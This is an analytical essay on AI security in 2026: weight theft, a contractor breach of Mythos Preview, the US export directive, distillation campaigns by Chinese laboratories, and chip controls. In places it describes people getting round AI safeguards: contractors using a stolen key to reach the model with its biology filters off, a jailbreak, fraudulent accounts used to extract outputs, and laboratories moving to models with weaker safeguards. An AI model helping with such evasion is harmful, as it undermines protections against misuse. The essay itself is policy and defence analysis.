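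Anthropic's known leaks in 2026 were mostly accidents. In March a configuration mistake left unpublished drafts publicly accessible, including one about Mythos, an unannounced model. A few days later the company accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public software update. Copies spread quickly, so competitors could study how the tool worked, but they did not get the model behind it.

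In a third exposure, a few contractors at data-labelling firms deliberately exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, and that for about two of them the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get the weights, so closing the route ended their access, which it would not have done if they had stolen a copy of the model.

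### Why the short record is weak evidence

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading model. Such a theft could go undetected, because a thief can run a copied model on his own computers. The CIA learned of Joshua Schulte's theft only because WikiLeaks published the files, and an intelligence service with a stolen model would have no reason to publish it.

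Companies may also stay silent about a theft they have noticed, as OpenAI did for more than a year after its 2023 intrusion. The absence of public reports is therefore only weak evidence that no leading model has been stolen. As an invented example, suppose someone believes there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen one, and that the public would have heard about only one in ten such thefts. The absence of any report should lower the estimate only to about 28 percent.

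The incidents that became public are also likely to be the clumsy ones. Ding pitched his plans to investors, and whoever leaked LLaMA put it on a public forum. These cases show that AI companies have been vulnerable to people who already had access, but not how often skilled intruders get in.

### The June 2026 limits on foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export control directive restricting who could use two of its models. It had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, while Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, was available only to vetted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order suspended access to both models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to be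 sure of complying.

American export rules already limited what a laboratory could share with its foreign staff. Applying the same idea to a commercial AI model meant that a company had to know the nationality of every user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation and says companies need to consider controls to check users' nationality. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the United States had never applied export controls directly to an AI model, and that the legal basis was contested.

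Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a commercial interest in presenting the order as a mistake. The shutdown was temporary, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026).

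If Anthropic was right about the reason for the order, it suited the problem poorly. A jailbreak works for Americans and foreigners alike, and a foreign spy can use an American's account. A limit based on nationality makes more sense for weights or research, which the government wants to keep from permanently leaving the country. Even for those, it would miss many thieves. Schulte was an American citizen, and Peter Williams, who sold American hacking tools to a Russian broker, came from a close ally.

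### Did a model break into classified systems?

The day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was describing a test in which the government used the model to look for weaknesses in its own networks, but the remark spread online as news that someone had hacked the NSA.

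Officials have supported only a weaker version of the claim. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, according to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems AP reports*. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, officials said that the model found flaws quickly but did not exploit them. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that Warner's words should not be taken literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats. The NSA has not said what the test found.

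The weaker claim is plausible, because in earlier tests Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years (The Next Web, 2026). If it also found serious flaws in classified networks, a government that stole such a model could use it to help steal other secrets. Such flaws would also weaken the case for protecting AI research by moving it onto classified networks.

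### The case for government-style secrecy

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues for putting the most advanced AI work under rules like those for nuclear secrets. He has written at length about the harms of excessive secrecy, but thinks commercial firms can't defend themselves against a determined state. He would leave low-risk models alone. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose safety tests, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms. He wants government-audited data centres and staff clearances for the riskiest models, along with a classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

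There is also an economic argument for requiring AI companies to improve their security. A company that protects its weights too little exposes others to harm from a theft, much as an official who overclassifies a document leaves others to bear the burden of secrecy. Suppose a security measure costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measure saves it an expected $200 million, so it has no commercial reason to pay. If the theft would also do $10 billion of harm to everyone else, the measure saves society as a whole an expected $1.2 billion. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

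Clearances would exclude many of the people who do the research. Tschirhart and Stockton cite an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never pass an American background check. Some would work for competitors abroad. The United States made this mistake in 1950, when it withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech, on suspicion of communism. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Tighter rules can also make people who stay feel like suspects. In its report on OpenAI's measures, the Financial Times mentioned concern about growing xenophobia in American technology companies.

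Even supporters of tighter security, including Rosen, acknowledge that it could slow the development of AI models. Rosen said that companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and limit what employees can see. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, doubted that engineers would accept a remote secret laboratory. "If you tell top engineers they have to go live in rural North Dakota", he said, they will join a startup instead. Nevo answered that even SL5 would impose the strictest rules only on the small groups that work directly with the weights.

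Nevo's answer works for weights but not for Arnold's proposal to classify methods. Researchers who can't discuss methods with colleagues may repeat each other's failures. Classification would also have to bind people at universities and small companies who have never worked for the government, or they could legally publish the same methods. The Restricted Data rules bind such people for nuclear weapons, but the *Progressive* case showed how hard the rules are to enforce against someone who works from open sources.

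The loss of outside scrutiny may be the most serious objection, because companies and governments can both be wrong about how safe a model is. In August Anthropic disclosed that some of its filters against biological weapons requests had been off for eleven months without the company noticing, and it corrected an earlier safety assessment. The public might not have learned of the lapse or the correction if the model and its safety reports had been classified. The June order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. On the day the Financial Times article appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for giving independent evaluators access to AI developers' internal systems.

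A government could clear some evaluators to inspect classified models, as it clears inspectors general today. They could catch errors, but they couldn't publish their evidence, and other researchers couldn't check it. Securing only the weights would interfere much less with evaluation, because an evaluator can usually test a model by sending it questions, without having a copy of the weights.

The best-supported part of the case for government involvement is therefore narrow, covering compulsory security standards for weights and help that only a government can give, such as the classified threat assessments Rosen wants companies to receive. Even this would take time. Arnold points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while new models arrive within months, so a company that starts now will train several more generations of models before the work is finished.

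## How AI capabilities spread without theft

A company can learn a great deal from a rival's AI without taking its weights. It can question the rival's models and train its own on the answers, which is called distillation. It can also hire the people who built the rival's models, read published research, or make the same discoveries independently. In 2026, distillation set American AI companies and their government against China.

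### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. In the original 2015 technique, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, training reduces the sum −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. For example, if the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" by giving Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 1 percent, the student learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

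A company that sells access to its model usually shows customers only the finished text, so a rival collects questions and the model's written answers, then trains its own model to predict the answers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is really training on synthetic data, which nearly every developer does. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

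The most useful text to copy is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, because it gives the student model the steps as well as the result. Leading companies now hide or summarize this reasoning, and rivals have tried to make the models reveal it. Guarding the weights does little to prevent distillation, which needs only the outputs that the company sells.

### What Anthropic says happened

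Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

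In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories, including the three from February.

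| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
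| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given | |

These counts are a poor measure of how much each company copied, because they cover different periods and different uses. Over ten days in June, Zhipu used most of about 3 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it may have copied a great deal without asking Claude many questions itself.

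Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, according to Anthropic. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, showed its customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, the copying also leaked customers' secrets back to an American company. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was using Moonshot's model when he asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. Another, who was handling data from a Russian defence agency, exposed working passwords for a government database.

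Blocking such campaigns is difficult because they use a grey market that also serves many other people. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes businesses that register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and resell model access to professors, programmers and hobbyists in China. Some charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, which they can afford partly because they use up free trial credits, split one subscription among several customers and sell records of conversations to companies as training data. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that the company banned.

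On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advised American companies to share information and, when they suspect copying, to alter their models' answers subtly to make them less useful for training. This could also make the answers worse for customers who are wrongly suspected.

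### How China and others replied

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about the advisory, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

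China's Commerce Ministry replied on the companies' behalf. In a statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that developers in both countries distill widely, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). On 9 September it called the advisory baseless and accused Washington of a double standard, on the grounds that American developers had distilled Chinese models. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) includes a translation.

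The ministry is right that American developers learn from Chinese models. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model it released in July, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But K2.5 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it. The ministry's reply addresses distillation as a technique but not Anthropic's more specific claims about fraud.

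American companies also disagree with each other. In a letter Nvidia published on 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asked policymakers not to confuse a normal training method with unauthorized copying. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese intellectual property specialist who thinks American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, while Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for its Fable model and Moonshot charges $15 for K3.

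### How much the copying helped

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. An article in Just Security likewise argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. The blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from leading models helps, but says it is far from the main reason for Chinese progress and that losing access would not slow the laboratories much.

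If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed in February, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion in a similar stage of training. Lambert thought the two companies' data could meaningfully improve a model. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but Anthropic's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times higher.

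The best evidence on what a student model gains comes from models whose developers distilled them openly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines smaller models that researchers trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, using only about 4 billion tokens. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. From this and other cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a laboratory needs several-fold, and by more for narrow skills, though it calls the evidence patchy. Distilled models also tend to do worse on broad knowledge than their scores on popular tests suggest.

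Distillation has probably become less important since 2024, because leading models now get more of their ability from reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from which attempts succeed. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a laboratory can't substitute a rival's text and must pay for its own computing. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes imitation as now the start of a long process. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a laboratory might do as well with a weaker open-weight model that it can download legally.

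Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to judge a particular case. The American agencies said that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But the June export order had limited customers to three days of Fable before July, so Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. This supports Lambert's view that Fable probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in a late stage of training, and it had much longer to copy older Claude models. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot was mainly about those older models.

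Distillation may matter more for safety than for the commercial race. Anthropic's safeguards do not pass to a student model, and the company says it found in its own experiments that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied text contains little about those subjects. If other researchers confirm this, blocking questions about dangerous topics would not prevent it, because answers containing only general reasoning would still help the student.

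### People, papers and rediscovery

Some knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs. California, where most of the largest American AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who move are not allowed to take files, but they still remember which experiments failed. Some moves help laboratories that are behind, while others help the leaders. Epoch AI notes that researchers have gone from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, and from universities to the richest laboratories. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

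Publication also helps the leaders. DeepSeek has published methods that make training and running models cheaper, and American companies can read its papers too. Chinese laboratories publish more of their methods than the leading American ones do, so if the American government stopped all exchange of ideas, it would also cut American companies off from useful research.

Others can often reproduce a new system even when the company that built it says little about how it works. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release despite having limited information. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used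 for o1, although the o1 figure is largely a guess. In both cases, the product's success showed rivals that the work was worth funding, much as Hiroshima did for physicists in other countries.

A laboratory can know that something works without knowing how to do it. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying ideas were easy, they would not need so many experiments. Even a laboratory that learned every detail on the day of a rival's release might need three months to train its own version, and the rival would keep improving during that time.

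### Measuring the lead time

Researchers usually measure the lead by counting the months between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, but it measured only cyber tasks. By comparison, GCHQ had its version of RSA for almost three and a half years before outsiders found the method, and the United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union.

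Test scores may make the gap look smaller than it is. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scores within three points of Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index. But Moonshot itself admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Critics suspected Chinese laboratories of training their models to do well on particular tests. Lambert agrees that the laboratories' approach to tests makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

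The method also measures the lead from a model's release, which can come well after the company first has the model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the real lead is seven months. This matters most for capabilities that a company decides not to release.

### Does holding a model back work?

Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organizations. In April 2026, the model became the first to complete a 32-step simulated cyberattack that AISI uses as a test. Such a model could help attackers, but defenders who get it early can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone else has it.

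Restricted release seems to have prevented distillation. In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, and that all seven laboratories had used models on general sale. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company might have missed a small campaign. But distillation needs a great many exchanges, which are much easier to spot among a few hundred known customers than among millions of strangers. Restricted access can still fail, as it did that spring when data-labelling contractors got into Mythos Preview.

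Restricting access to Mythos Preview could not stop another company from building a model with the same ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly completed the same simulation in May, a month after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI then had to decide who could use it and for what. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders perhaps a month in which only one company had a model known to have this ability. The dates come from tests, so the real interval could be shorter or longer.

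Open-weight models would take longer. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applied to the whole simulation, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April performance between August and November 2026. The lag may be longer for the simulation than for shorter tasks, because a model that fails any one of the 32 steps fails to finish, so small differences in ability can have a large effect. A model that completes each step 98 percent of the time finishes all 32 about 52 percent of the time, while one that completes each step 90 percent of the time finishes about 3 percent of the time.

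Companies can also release a model to the public and restrict only its dangerous uses. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Even the best safeguards on one model therefore protect a capability only if every other model with that capability is about as well protected.

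*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on the blog Interconnected, argues that a permanent end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt small independent laboratories most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. If so, companies that hold back their models can delay distillers but cannot rely on a lasting lead.

### What a rival saves by waiting

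Even a country that gets no help from distillation can wait for the capability to become cheaper. Developers keep finding training methods that need less computing power, and chips keep improving. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls *g*-fold each year, a training run that costs *C* today will cost *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The table applies this formula to a run that costs $1 billion today.

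| Years of waiting | Cost if *g* = 3 | Cost if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |

A group with $10 million to spend would have to wait about 4.2 years at *g* = 3 and 2.6 years at *g* = 6.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues found a faster rate, though they considered it broadly consistent with earlier work. The same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from advanced AI, suggested that the figure for catching up might be as high as 60. These estimates cover only computing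 power, so cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

At *g* = 60, the $1 billion run would cost less than $5,000 after three years, which is hard to believe. A rate that high may be possible briefly after a big discovery, such as reasoning models, but it probably can't continue for several years. It could also reflect models that score well on a test without having all of the original model's skills.

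The lower costs cover only one successful training run, but a laboratory also has to pay researchers and run experiments that fail. Some improvements also save more on large training runs than on small ones, so a poor group would gain less from them than a rich one. *g* also depends partly on how freely knowledge spreads. A group that can't hire experienced people, read about new methods or copy a better model's answers would have to find the savings itself, so its costs would fall more slowly.

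A four-month lead is the time the next-best laboratories, which already have large budgets and good engineers, need to catch up. Much smaller groups have to wait until costs fall far enough for them to afford the same capability. A capability that would be worrying in the hands of a single malicious group could therefore stay out of reach of most such groups for years after a Chinese laboratory has it, unless that laboratory releases the weights. Releasing them would let other groups use the model without paying to train one. Moonshot promised to release K3's weights at its launch.

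### Chips compared with uranium

Some people hope that controls on advanced AI chips can do what Oppenheimer expected of controls on nuclear materials. The chips are scarce, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a data centre with many thousands of them uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Governments can count the chips and require licences to export them.

The comparison is fairly good for training a new model but much weaker for using an existing one, because a bomb uses up its uranium, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy and run them repeatedly.

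Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. By a common rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so a 10,000-token answer takes about 7 × 10^14 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, enough to produce more than 5 billion such answers. Chip controls that prevent a group from training a model like R1 would therefore do little to stop it from using a copy.

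Controls on chips could still limit how much a country uses an AI capability it has acquired. A criminal who wants help with one attack needs very little computing power, but a government that wants a million copies of a model to do research around the clock needs a large data centre. Controlling chips is closer to controlling uranium when a capability becomes dangerous only at that scale.

### Do chip controls preserve a lead?

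The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The argument for the restrictions is that computing power decides which laboratories can lead. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that distillation, copied ideas and clever engineering can fully make up for a gap that large. American companies are also building data centres faster than Chinese companies can. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to shrink much over the next two or three years, and it quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying the gap may be widening.

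Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory needs advanced chips to train on the text it has copied. That is true, but as Lambert points out, a laboratory that copies reasoning from Claude also benefits from computing that Anthropic paid for. He still thinks restricting chips would do more than trying to stop distillation, because false accounts are much easier to obtain than tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

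One argument against the controls is that after more than three years, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind. Chinese laboratories can rent computing power abroad or buy smuggled chips. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and Epoch AI thinks China has a growing chance of catching up in chip production in the longer term. Political support for enforcement has been uneven too. In June the US government prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting that Uren cites.

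The short lag does not show that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how long it would have been without them. A rough calculation suggests that something else is also narrowing the gap. If a laboratory had a tenth of the leader's computing power and everything else were equal, it would reach the leader's present capability once the computing power required had fallen tenfold. That would take about 15 months at *g* = 6 and about 25 months at *g* = 3, both much longer than four months. If distillation cut the laboratory's requirement to a third, the delay at *g* = 6 would still be about eight months.

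Part of the remaining difference may come from comparing yearly budgets instead of the largest training runs. Some companies' budgets differ by roughly ten to one, but the gap between their largest runs may be smaller. Tests that overstate the follower's abilities, copied ideas, or a higher value of *g* could also explain some of the difference. By the same calculation, a wider gap in chips would lengthen the lead only slowly. At *g* = 6, increasing the leader's advantage from ten times to a hundred times would add 15 months.

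Fifteen months could be very useful to defenders, or to a laboratory whose models help it develop the next generation. It would be less useful for keeping a fixed capability from everyone else. Chip controls can slow the laboratories that train new models, but they have little effect on people who download the weights after one of those laboratories publishes them.
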